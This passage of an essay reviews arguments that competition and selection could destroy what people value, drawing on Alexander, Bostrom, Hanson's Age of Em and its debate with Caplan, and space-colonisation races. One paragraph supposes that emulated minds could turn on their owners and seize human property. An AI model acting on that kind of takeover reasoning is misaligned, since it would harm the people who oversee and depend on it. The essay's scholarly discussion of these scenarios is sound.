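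The charge of selfishness is also less damaging to Alexander's argument about selection. He says he is not accusing capitalists of greed, since even a generous manufacturer will go bankrupt if competition is intense enough. The weak point is the assumption that competition is that intense. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Perfect Competition* that perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what helps competitors win, and that competition must be imperfect because plenty of value remains. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he suggests that people who despair about such traps are treating competition as effectively perfect, at least over time. He observes that kingdoms, for instance, do not reliably expand to their breaking points.

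This is good evidence about the past and present, but weaker evidence about the future, because some of the imperfections are the same spare resources and human limits that Alexander expects technology to remove. Artir's example of two rivals escaping a trap also shows a possible downside to escaping. PayPal and Elon Musk's company X.com were exhausting themselves competing for the same market, and they ended the fight in 2000 by merging into a single company. This may have been worse for their customers, since competition that is ruinous for sellers can mean lower prices for buyers.

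### One name for unlike problems

Artir also argues that Alexander mixes problems with different causes, including ignorance, irrationality, bad incentives and the flaws of human biology. In a dollar auction, for example, people bid for a dollar bill, and the runner-up must also pay their bid. Bidders keep going to avoid losing what they have already bid, and Alexander says somebody can end up paying $10. Artir blames ignorance, because one person could stop the game by explaining the rules in advance. He attributes Las Vegas, where Alexander says he "saw Moloch", mostly to biology, since casinos exploit a quirk in how the brain responds to rewards. He denies that corporate subsidies are a trap, because the corporations want them.

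Another of Alexander's examples shows why the differences matter. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Everybody hates the rules but complies because they expect the others to enforce them. Artir replies that a family could admit to each other over dinner that the system was absurd, then tell their friends, until it fell apart. That could work, because nobody would have any reason to continue once they expected everyone else to stop. The same conversations would not clean the lake, because a farmer who was certain the others would filter could still make an extra $299 by not filtering. Even in the shock country, talking is dangerous. If each conversation had a 1 per cent chance of reaching an informer, the chance of getting through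 a hundred safely would be about 37 per cent.

One could defend the single name by pointing out that removing a villain would not solve any of these problems, and that one can lead to another, as when the conscientious fish farmers go bankrupt. Those are reasons to study them together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. For example, polluted lakes are common, but that is very weak evidence about whether selection will eventually eliminate art.

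Artir thinks Alexander makes roughly this leap. He says Alexander's essay builds up from everyday traps that people know how to solve to two that nobody has solved: competition among copied minds and a superintelligence with bad goals. Artir doesn't claim to have an answer to either, but he says people are "quite safe until those problems hit us". Alexander could accept nearly everything Artir says about fisheries and sweatshops and still worry about copied minds, which are a large part of why he wants a single power with human values to rule everything.

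## How selection could remove what people value

In Alexander's example, rats stop making art because the artists die out. This is a simple version of an argument Bostrom had published ten years earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Bostrom was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, we can trust evolution to keep leading somewhere good because it has led from simple unconscious life to beings that can think and enjoy things.

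He gives two reasons for doubt. One is that the past success may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 per cent of planets before anyone evolves who can wonder about it. The wonderers on the remaining planets would look back on the same record of progress that we do, so the record doesn't show that the odds were good. The other reason is that even a dependable trend can end when conditions change. His case for taking that possibility seriously has five premises:

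1. Agents differ in how much they spend on things other than growth, such as leisure, art or friendship.
2. They pass these differences on to their children, copies or imitators.
3. Agents who spend less on such things grow faster.
4. Nothing restrains the faster growers, or makes up the difference to the slower ones.
5. The traits that help agents grow are not the traits that make their lives worth living.

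If all five are true for long enough, the things people value will take up a shrinking share of the world and may vanish. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think that this is, or is not, the default course of events.

Nick Bostrom uses "eudaemonic", from the Greek for living well, to describe agents who are conscious and do some things for their own sake. They compete with fitness-maximisers, who give up anything that doesn't help them multiply.

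### Two scenarios

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve mind uploading. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices, and use the scans to build a computer model of its neurons and their connections that worked like the original brain. The resulting upload could copy itself almost instantly.

In the first scenario, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so the standard spreads. Uploads begin hiring an arithmetic module when they need one and stop maintaining their own ability. Later they do the same with language, and finally with decisions about their own lives, which they leave to an executive module that reads their goals and manages their assets.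 Some uploads still prefer to do these things themselves, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, but more efficient rivals gradually displace them.

Selection could produce a rich economy, full of structures more intricate than any that exist now, but with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom compares these structures to corporations, which most people assume have no feelings beyond those of their staff, though these structures would have no staff. He fears that the successful machines would not be conscious, so no one would benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing brains, since he thinks a mind on silicon could matter just as much.

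Two steps in this story are uncertain. First, Bostrom admits that the most efficient unit may turn out to be about the size of a human mind, for instance if a mathematics module works well only with a language module made to fit it. Second, productive systems may not be able to do without consciousness. Nobody knows whether it always accompanies some useful kind of processing, but if it does, selection will preserve it whether or not anyone cares about it. If consciousness disappeared, the market would not reveal the loss, because a customer who pays for a calculation gets the same answer from a conscious supplier as from an unconscious one.

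Bostrom's second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", avoids these uncertainties, because the workers may stay conscious. Humans enjoy jokes, games, love and parenthood because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different environment, the fittest way of life might be constant, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, which would leave conscious workers with little to enjoy.

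### The arithmetic of slow decline

Let the faster type grow at a continuous rate *g* per year and the slower type at *g* − 0.01, which is one percentage point less. If they start with equal numbers, the ratio of slow to fast after *t* years is:

*e*^((*g* − 0.01)*t*) ÷ *e*^(*gt*) = *e*^(−0.01*t*)

The overall growth rate *g* cancels out. The ratio falls to one in a thousand when 0.01*t* = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, or after about 690 years. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, it would take about 6,900 years.

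The decline of eudaemonic agents may be only relative. If they grew at 2 per cent a year and fitness-maximisers at 3 per cent, the eudaemonic agents would still multiply a millionfold in 690 years. Bostrom thinks even this would be a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Growth on that scale would also run into physical limits. Once the total population stopped growing, the number of eudaemonic agents would fall along with their share.

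The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same for seven centuries, both types remain free to compete for the same resources, and no one changes sides. The last assumption makes a surprising difference. If 0.1 per cent of the faster type adopt the slower way of life each year, and nobody moves the other way, the slower type settles permanently at 10 per cent of the population, the conversion rate divided by the growth gap. People leaving the slower type would hasten its decline. Bostrom therefore notes that if eudaemonic agents sometimes have offspring who don't share their tastes, at least as many converts must replace them.

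### *The Age of Em*

The most detailed account of competing digital minds is Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), about a world of brain emulations, or "ems". Hanson tries to use standard social science, instead of hopes or fears, to predict what would happen if people made no special effort to prevent it. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and critic of Hanson's, praises the book's ambition in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It.

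Hanson's central prediction is that wages would fall close to the cost of running an em. Suppose that cost is $1 an hour, including hardware, power and cooling, and that an em's work sells for $5. Anyone could profit by running another copy, and competition among the copies would lower the wage until it was close to $1. Skill would offer little protection, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a janitor. Hanson therefore expects an em economy to employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours does, with much less inequality in wages, though not necessarily in wealth.

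He explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to be copied and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Bill Woolsey, a commenter on one of Caplan's posts, questioned the first assumption. He pointed out that human populations grew because people wanted sex, and asked why anyone would make so many ems when no such side effect would increase their numbers. Bostrom's paper suggests an answer: at least some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and their copies would soon outnumber everyone else. A state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all reproduce freely would quickly go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

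Hanson also estimates that the em economy would double in size every month. If the faster type grew at that rate and its rival grew 1 per cent more slowly, the thousandfold decline would take about 83 years. Caplan thinks the estimate is absurd, because growth that fast would have to overcome many bottlenecks, from zoning laws to shortages of raw materials. Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that growth sped up enormously both times. But selection among ems doesn't require such growth, because even with a fixed stock of computers, owners could replace one kind of em with another as fast as they could load the software.

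### Would these lives be good?

Hanson thinks ems could have decent lives. They would be poor, but they would never have to be hungry, ill or exhausted, and most of their jobs would involve some thought. Poverty would hurt their pride less than it does ours, since nearly everyone would be poor. He also notes that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) doubts that this would comfort a middle-class parent whose child was going to live that way.

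Caplan's main objection is that employers would copy humble workaholics with almost no private life and threaten them with pain, since ems could not quit. Hanson answers that most people in history have not been slaves, and that threats of pain seem to help only with simple physical work. He thinks ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by torture.

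In a rejoinder, also on Econlib (2016), Caplan says research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to leave. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. He accepts that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was usually unproductive, but says the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. He adds that threats work badly when masters don't know what their slaves can do. An owner who killed everyone below the ninetieth percentile of output would lose nine-tenths of the workforce. An em's owner would have much better information, because most ems would be copies of a few well-known people.

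The Soviet bomb is only one case, as Caplan says, and the scientists may have had other motives. But Hanson's evidence comes largely from free workers, and he and Caplan disagree about whether ems would be free. Caplan expects slavery at the start, because few people or legal systems would regard ems as human. In *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that the first scans would destroy the brain. So the first people scanned would either expect ems to be treated well or have to be killed against their will. That may help the first ems, but it is less reassuring for later copies, because their owners would no longer need a living volunteer.

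Alexander worries instead that competition would keep stripping away human traits. Hanson quotes his review at length in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. Alexander expects employers to suppress ems' sex drives almost immediately and to give them stimulants until they can think only about the task in front of them. He wonders what consciousness would mean for such workers. He thinks the economy might eventually need nothing human.

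Hanson replies that many of these traits are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people form and keep relationships. He points out that Alexander is a full-time psychiatrist who writes long essays in his spare time, and would probably not get more done on drugs that stopped his mind from wandering. This is a good reply to the claim that human traits would disappear at once, but it is weaker over longer periods, because usefulness preserves breaks and love only as long as no more efficient substitute exists. A commenter notes that an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power could take over a whole industry. Hanson limits his argument to the early em era and says he isn't offering long-term assurances.

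Caplan finds most of the book's scenario cheerful. In a later Econlib summary, he says that ems' lives would be "hard, if not hellish" if they were conscious, but he doubts that they would be, and he expects biological humans to live very comfortably on their investments. His optimism depends on the ems being docile. The ems whose lives would matter most on his account, those with human psychology, might turn on their owners. They would think so fast that a hundred of their generations could pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be about 40 per cent.

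### Why selection looks weak today

People in rich countries do not behave like fitness-maximisers. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Human desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist, and our genes have not had time to adapt to the new ones. If technology and society stopped changing, he would expect people to evolve a direct wish for children or a strong dislike of contraception. Culture could change faster than genes. He mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

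Hanson expects this mismatch to end with the "dream time", his name for the present era. *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, at First Things, quotes him calling it the most "deluded and unadaptive" era ever. His main example is the fall in birth rates as countries grew rich, which he thinks will puzzle our descendants. He restates the wider argument in *Dreamtime Drift*, at Overcoming Bias. Our distant ancestors lived in small, separate societies with little innovation, incomes near subsistence and behaviour well suited to their circumstances. He expects our distant descendants to live similarly because, as he argues in the *Introduction* to The Age of Em, physics will eventually limit growth and innovation, and the distances of space will divide civilisation into local cultures. Unless a government spanning the universe prevents it, he expects people will then "awake from our dreamtime".

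In *Staying Like Foragers*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that the change may begin much sooner, with descendants of groups such as the Amish and the strictly observant Jewish Haredim building the civilisations that replace ours. These groups would have to keep having many children and keep those children in the community for many generations, which the Quiverfull movement has found difficult. This would also be an odd example of selection destroying value, because these groups devote a lot of time to family and worship. A world they inherited would have lost some people's values but kept others that many people share.

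Assadi considers evidence that whole societies can also resist competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and using more of it would reduce the harm to health from pollution. Constitutions and religious customs can last for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit.

Such examples weaken the third premise less than they seem to, because a practice can be costly without slowing growth. Suppose a country spends 10 per cent of its income on festivals, takes the money from private consumption, and invests as much as its rivals. It will have less left to consume than they do, but it won't fall further behind each year. The festivals would slow growth if the money came from investment, or if the society lived near subsistence, where every extra meal could keep another person alive.

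In his first reply, Assadi argues that if there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from fixed resources, growth in income per head must eventually stop. At 2 per cent a year, incomes would multiply by about 10⁸⁶ in ten thousand years, so growth will probably end fairly soon by the standards of the long-run future. Population growth might then bring incomes back down to subsistence, unless birth rates stayed low.

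Assadi's second reply is that technology now changes too fast for selection to take full effect. A practice may be an advantage under one technology and useless under the next. A group that grows one percentage point a year faster than its rival gains only about 65 per cent on it in fifty years, and a new technology could then reverse the advantage. If innovation slowed, the same gap could persist for centuries. The argument seems sound for farms and states, but it depends on how fast selection acts relative to the pace of invention. Digital minds that could copy themselves in minutes might go through many generations between one invention and the next, so selection could take full effect among them even while technology kept changing.

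ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on a history blog, raises a broader objection to arguments of this kind. Exponential population growth will outrun production given unlimited time, but the farming era was finite, and Malthus mistook it for humanity's permanent condition. This is a good warning against treating past subsistence societies as a law of history. But Bostrom's argument only needs his premises to be true at the same time for perhaps a few centuries, or much less if minds can be copied.

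### Could property rights protect them?

Eudaemonic agents who value their way of life might pay to keep it. People today buy concert tickets without a subsidy, and a rich upload could keep its hobbies and live off its savings. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might fail. More productive rivals could take their property by force or by influencing the law. Their values might change. The survival of the eudaemonic type is also a public good, so even if everyone wanted it, each might leave the others to pay for it, as the fish farmers did with their filters.

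Open conflict would not necessarily wipe out eudaemonic agents, since they could belong to the same alliances as their competitors. If advanced minds could prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning one and be safe from then on. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and risky way to reach a peace that people could have arranged at the start.

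He also considers preventing fitness-maximisers from arising. Software can check that a copy is exact, so random mutations need not be a problem. But minds also change through learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules, and stopping these changes might require a society where nobody was allowed to experiment. Prevention would be too late in any case, because some people already have fitness-maximising tendencies.

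Bostrom prefers to change which traits selection favours. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that uploads outsourced only the tasks where outsourcing helped most. But a state that did this alone would grow more slowly than its neighbours, and selection would resume between states. It might even abandon the policy early if it foresaw this. Bostrom therefore thinks only a singleton could control evolution.

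### Could fitness and value coincide?

The fifth premise would be false if competition rewarded the things that make life good. It has sometimes done so, since evolution produced every human pleasure. Bostrom discusses one way this could continue. Dancing, poetry and jokes may have evolved partly as signals that are hard to fake, as the peacock's tail did. Only a healthy bird can grow such a tail, so peahens prefer males that have one. Future minds might keep art for similar reasons.

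He is doubtful. Many such displays help animals attract mates, and uploads would not need mates. They might also be able to prove their qualities with fewer resources, just as banks now ask borrowers for financial statements and largely ignore an expensive watch. And an extravagant display can be worthless in itself. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth. Selection for impressive signals might produce something as beautiful as the nightingale's song, but it might also produce something closer to a toad's croak.

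Competition also rewards agents for what they do, and their feelings matter to it only if they affect what they do. Assadi imagines digital minds evolving to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Either change might raise output. Worlds of happy workaholics and terrified ones could therefore be equally fit, and which one arises might depend on engineering details that nobody selected for their moral effects. Agents with ordinary values might also copy the fittest strategy and put off enjoying themselves, which matters most in a race to settle space.

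### Would an unchosen future be bad?

A future that nobody chose need not be bad, since many people today are glad to live in the world that farming produced. But the survival of the fittest doesn't guarantee a good future. If a plague killed every mammal, Bostrom says, the germs would have proved fitter, but the result would still be terrible.

Assadi thinks an evolutionary future could well be an existential catastrophe, but he leaves the question open. Selective advantage and goodness are different properties, and it would be strange if they matched perfectly. If the best possible future is vastly better than a merely good one, most of the possible value could be lost even if the two properties matched fairly closely. But comparing a future with the best possible one is a demanding standard, and a future that people chose deliberately might fall just as far short if they chose unwisely.

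How much is lost also depends on whether the fitness-maximisers compete for existing resources or create new ones. Bostrom acknowledges that some could be useful, such as unconscious robots that own property and add to total wealth. Suppose eudaemonic agents hold all of a world's 100 units of resources. If fitness-maximisers arrive and increase the total to 100,000, the eudaemonic agents' share could fall to 1 per cent and they would still have 1,000 units, ten times what they began with. If the total stayed at 100, the same share would leave them with one unit.

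Bostrom's two scenarios should be judged separately. On almost any view, a world with no conscious beings has nobody for whom it could be good, however productive it is. The world of *The Age of Em* is much harder to judge. Hanson counts its enormous population as a gain if most ems find their lives worth living. Someone who thinks a good life needs leisure may disagree, even if the ems are content. The ems' preference for work may not reassure such a person, because employers would have copied them for that preference.

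## Competition to settle space

Selection has the most scope where there are many generations, plenty of room and no government. Settling space might provide all three, and Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* works out what would follow.

### Hanson's frontier

Hanson uses "oasis" for a place rich in resources, such as a star, and "seed" for a vessel that can start a colony there. Colonists land, build up their resources and launch seeds towards other oases. They choose how long to wait before launching, how many seeds to launch, and how far and how fast to send them. They can also put more resources into each seed to harden it against dust and radiation. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it.

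The central equation gives the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next region:

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) ÷ (*C* × *A*)

- *T* is the time from one landing to the next, *x* is the distance flown and *v* is the speed of the seeds. The flight takes *x*/*v* years, so the colony has *T* − *x*/*v* years to grow before launch.
- *R* is the amount the colony can spend on seeds after growing for that long.
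- *C* is the cost of launching one more seed, which depends on its speed and hardness.
- *A* is the number of seeds colonists must launch for one to survive the flight.

At the very edge of settlement, the strategy that prevails is the one that advances fastest without dying out:

maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1

If *G* were greater than 1 at the edge, some colonists could launch slightly earlier or fly slightly farther and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. So *G* falls to 1, and on average only one seed from each oasis founds a new colony, however many the colonists launch.

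In an example with invented figures, each seed takes one unit of resources to make and flies at half the speed of light, and collisions destroy half of the remaining seeds every 10 light-years. Growth slows as a colony uses up its oasis.

| Years of growth | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 20 light-years | 140 | 14% of light speed |
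| 200 | 64 | 60 light-years | 320 | 19% of light speed |
| 400 | 256 | 80 light-years | 560 | 14% of light speed |

Colonists who wait 200 years outrun those who wait less or more. A group that follows the same schedule but spends 1 per cent of its resources on art can launch slightly fewer seeds, so it has to aim them slightly nearer. After a million years it is about 280 light-years behind, and its rivals have had first choice of every oasis ahead of it.

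Hardening seeds can be worthwhile even if each one takes vastly more resources to build. If seeds face a constant risk per light-year, halving that risk reduces *A* to its square root. When *A* is a trillion, a million of the tougher seeds are therefore worth as much as a trillion plain ones. Halving the risk again reduces the number needed to a thousand.

### What the frontier leaves behind

Bad luck will make many colonists fall behind the edge, where others may already have taken their targets. Hanson describes their choices with a second equation:

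*U*(*r*, *t*) = max [*G* × *Q* × *U*(*r* + *x*, *t* + *T*)]

*U*(*r*, *t*) is the value of founding a colony at distance *r* from the origin at time *t*, and *Q* is the chance that a seed finds its oasis unoccupied. In the equation, a colony has value only through the later colonies it can produce. Colonists who inherit these preferences would therefore keep heading for the frontier even with little hope of reaching it, and few would stay to build a lasting civilisation.

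Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists would use up whatever supports rapid growth, but might ignore most starlight because collecting it would take too long to help them grow. He suggests that a wave of alien settlers could have passed our region long ago and left it looking much as it does now.

Hanson's 2008 essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* is less bleak about the regions behind the frontier. A colony might not use up everything when it launches its seeds, and the few colonists who remained could give up the race, develop their oasis and resettle the empty ones nearby. Because this would hinder the frontier so little, selection against it would be weak. These regions could then become "lively and full", and their character would depend on which frontier colonists had left people there.

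Hanson gives his assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He also thinks frontier colonists could find value and happiness in their hard lives.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Some colonists might leave settlers behind by accident, and others could plan to do so. Carl Shulman made an argument of this kind in 2012. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik 2013) cites it alongside a more general argument by Paul Christiano.

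Shulman imagines two civilisations that start expanding near each other at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians could do little to secure a good future. But if the two split the universe evenly and without waste, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

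Shulman's solution is for the Eudaimonians to expand almost exactly as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating good lives. Their probes would need just one extra instruction, saying what to do after the expansion. Any probe that can build a colony must already store an AI system, star maps and a huge technical library, and he estimates that the instruction might add one part in a billion to this data. It could even be a simple order to obey messages that arrive later. Since data storage would be a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.

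While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99. The gap is about four light-days, much less than the differences collisions or the uneven spacing of stars would cause. The art-loving colonists in the earlier example fell much further behind because they spent something at every stop.

In an endless universe, even this tiny penalty would eventually be decisive. If the Eudaimonians began with a lead of 10 light-years, the Locusts would catch them after 10 trillion light-years, and could then enclose them and take everything beyond. But cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before then.

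Shulman also expects the Eudaimonians to waste less. Early in the race, they too might dismantle whole solar systems to gain speed, since going faster could bring them many more colonies. As empty galaxies ran out, they would have less to win and would stop doing this. The Locusts would continue, perhaps using up a solar system for a tiny chance of getting one more probe to the frontier.

The argument works only if the Eudaimonians get a substantial share of the first wave and can hold what they settle, and if their probes keep the same goals for billions of years. Shulman, like Bostrom, thinks error-checking could make accidental changes to software extremely rare. Hanson agreed in reply that patient colonists could keep a large share of whatever nobody had burned, but he thought doing so would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

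The race would also be morally bad in one respect if the probes were conscious and suffered. Shulman expects this to matter little overall, because the probes would be mostly fuel, shielding and machinery, with much less room for computation than the worlds they later built.

### Patience without space travel

Christiano's version of the argument applies to any long competition. He writes, "What natural selection selects for is patience." Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources first as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, so if both plan well, selection need not favour the selfish one.

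An investor who reinvests everything eventually becomes much richer than one who spends part of each year's return. Christiano thinks people who care about distant outcomes will gain influence in a similar way, including through politics and by having more children.

Evolution has not worked like this so far, because animals mostly follow short-term drives and don't work backwards from a distant goal. Human parents also cannot copy their values into their children, and a foundation's values drift towards those of the staff it hires. Digital successors could remove much of this difficulty, because their makers might choose the successors' values directly. Christiano expects a bargain among humanity's long-term values to be, by his own standards, perhaps 10 times worse than getting exactly what he wants, rather than 1,000 times worse.

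Tomasik accepts that strategic altruists might survive but doubts they would win. Egoists can be patient too, especially if they expect to live for billions of years. He also can't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace corporations and rich people who already plan shrewdly over shorter periods. Such people can invest in AGI companies and try to influence the systems those companies build.

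Tomasik suspects that much of today's compassion is a by-product of emotions that competition could weed out. Cooperation between powerful agents would probably last because it benefits them, but this gives them no reason to care about animals or weak digital minds. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) adds that even space settlement shaped by human values would be more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it.

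These objections concern how many Eudaimonians there would be and what they would do with their share, but they don't challenge Shulman's speed calculation. If 1 per cent of the first wave were patient altruists, they might keep roughly that share under his argument, but it gives no reason to expect the share to grow.

### Going directly to distant galaxies

In Hanson's model, settlers make a long series of short hops. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 60 light-years, for instance, would take about 1,700 generations. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described a much more direct method. A civilisation would use a small part of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and each probe would copy itself to settle the stars there.

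Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that short hops give evolutionary pressure many generations to act, while the direct method gives it few. If 0.1 per cent of colonies in each generation permanently lost the instruction to create good lives, 99.7 per cent would still have it after three generations, but only about 18 per cent would after 1,700. The share would be lower still if the colonies that lost the instruction had any advantage over the others.

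Direct travel would not end the competition, however. Sandberg supposes that a group turns a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. If the conversion is perfect, the probes reach a speed of

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. As an example, let one group have 100 units of resources and spend 60 on probes, which reach 80 per cent of light speed. A rival with 110 units could build identical probes and launch them at about 84 per cent. If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one can send a probe to every target its rival has chosen and arrive first.

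This is a problem for Shulman's even split. The Eudaimonians can put off creating good lives during the race, but they may have used resources on them before it began. Starting with 10 per cent less could then lose them far more than 10 per cent of the universe. The richer group's advantage would disappear if both could reach the same top speed, as they may if dust and radiation limit how fast probes can travel. The outcome would then depend partly on chance, and both groups might use up resources sending extra probes to improve their odds. Even two groups of patient altruists with different ideals could end up doing this, because it requires no change in what anybody wants.

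A few stops can also be worthwhile. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group that launches at 83 per cent of light speed reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A slower rival would take 361 years if it went directly, but 214 if it first gathered resources from nearby stars. Stops also extend the range of slower probes, since the expansion of the universe gradually slows their progress. Probes at half the speed of light could travel about 4 billion light-years after a single launch, or 7.5 billion if they stopped to regain speed every billion years. The limit, at the speed of light, is about 15 billion. Such journeys would still involve far fewer generations than Hanson's.

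The forum post *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* argues that settlers could compete even during the long flights. It proposes that probes should collect matter and copy themselves on the way, so that a swarm could settle an entire galaxy when it arrived. The swarm might carry a whole society that researched better engines during the journey. The fastest travellers would reach new matter first and push some of it backwards to keep up their speed, making that matter harder for followers to use. The post raises the concern that settlers would burn much of the reachable universe as rocket fuel.

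A commenter objects that a probe must either stop to collect matter or accelerate that matter to its own speed, either of which takes a lot of energy. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes about three and a half times the kinetic energy and raises the speed by less than 1 per cent. The author replies that probes could stop rarely enough to average over 90 per cent of light speed, and would compete to make fewer stops. If so, there would again be long flights and few generations, although each flight could contain a society whose values might change.

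Sandberg doubts that settlers would use up much of the universe just to travel faster. The volume of space they must harvest for fuel grows in proportion to the energy they need, so its radius grows only with the cube root of that energy. He makes an exception for racers at the speed limit who are gambling on a small chance of a large gain.

Hanson's prediction is strongest if settlement takes thousands of generations and goals change along the way, or if colonists must use resources on the things they value at every stop. His 1998 model deliberately ignores changes in the universe as a whole, so the race it describes has no end. Shulman's reply is strongest if there are few journeys and copying is reliable, and it requires the patient side to start with enough resources. I think Shulman has the better argument about selection over cosmic distances, because his side can postpone nearly all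 use of resources on what it values and the race does have an end. Hanson's concern about waste is harder to answer, since well-informed racers might cause waste even without selection.

### Could anyone police the frontier?

An authority that all settlers had to obey might prevent the waste, but Phil Torres argues in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that no authority could control them all. As settlers adapted to different worlds and redesigned their bodies and minds, they would become separate species with different cultures. They would find it hard to trust one another, and each might see the others' defences as preparations for attack. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape this kind of fear by accepting a common ruler, whom he called Leviathan, but Torres thinks space is too large for one.

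The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years away. News of a revolt there would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 to arrive, giving the rebels a century to prepare. Torres doesn't expect deterrence to prevent attacks either, because victims might not know who had attacked them and a strong enough first strike could make retaliation impossible.

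The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) points out that this shows, at most, that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. Colonies that rarely communicate and don't share resources may have little to fight about, and people might not care what their neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. This argument is persuasive for settled colonies, but less so for Hanson's frontier, where rivals want the same empty stars.

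Cirkovic (2018) makes a broader reply in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, objecting that Torres treats all distances alike. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours. They take years or decades to reach nearby stars, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. Only settlement of the whole galaxy or beyond would bring delays of millennia or more. The comparison with empires understates interstellar delays, since Roman messengers usually needed weeks or months, but he is right that distance would not prevent government within the solar system.

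Cirkovic also thinks interstellar plunder would rarely be worthwhile, partly because defenders would have a large advantage and partly because so many other stars would be undefended. He expects minds that are no longer biological to lose the aggression and territorial instincts that natural selection gave us. But Hanson's model works without those instincts, because it assumes only that colonists differ in how fast they expand and pass those differences on. Cirkovic himself relies on selection later in the same paper, when he argues that a civilisation devoted to making spaceships would outcompete one devoted to making paperclips.

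Even an authority that never fought a war would struggle to catch settlers who broke its rules. Suppose a group leaves at 90 per cent of light speed, and the police follow a century later at 99 per cent. The police catch up after 1,000 years, 990 light-years from home. If both travel at the same top speed, the police never catch up. Hanson therefore thinks central control could last only while the home system was still growing or innovating quickly enough to send richer, more advanced expeditions after the rule-breakers. Once technology stopped improving, the home system could not control a large enough group of varied and fast-moving settlers.

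The authority would have a better chance if it controlled departures. It might also have time to agree on rules, because Sandberg calculates that leaving later with faster craft can mean arriving sooner. On a journey of a billion light-years at close to light speed, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A weaker group would still have a reason to leave early and in secret, since it would expect to lose an open race once the technology was mature.

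Sandberg warns that settlers could waste a great deal if they lost contact before establishing good rules. He cites an argument that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. Hanson describes an extreme safeguard, in which a central government gives all colonists nearly the same personality and the colonists prevent any deviation in themselves, their neighbours and their descendants. Cirkovic finds the suppression of diversity repugnant, and argues that attempts to impose uniformity have caused the worst atrocities in human history. A narrower rule, such as a limit on how much of each star system settlers may burn for speed, would leave them much freer. But its designers would have to build it into the probes before launch, and could do little to correct a mistake afterwards.

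## Competition among AI systems and their users

Hanson's colonists and Bostrom's uploads belong to a distant future, but a similar process could begin much sooner, in an economy where firms, governments and households give AI more and more of their work. It would require only that people who handed decisions to AI did better than people who didn't, and that the AI systems that won the most business differed from the ones that served people best.

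### Earlier accounts

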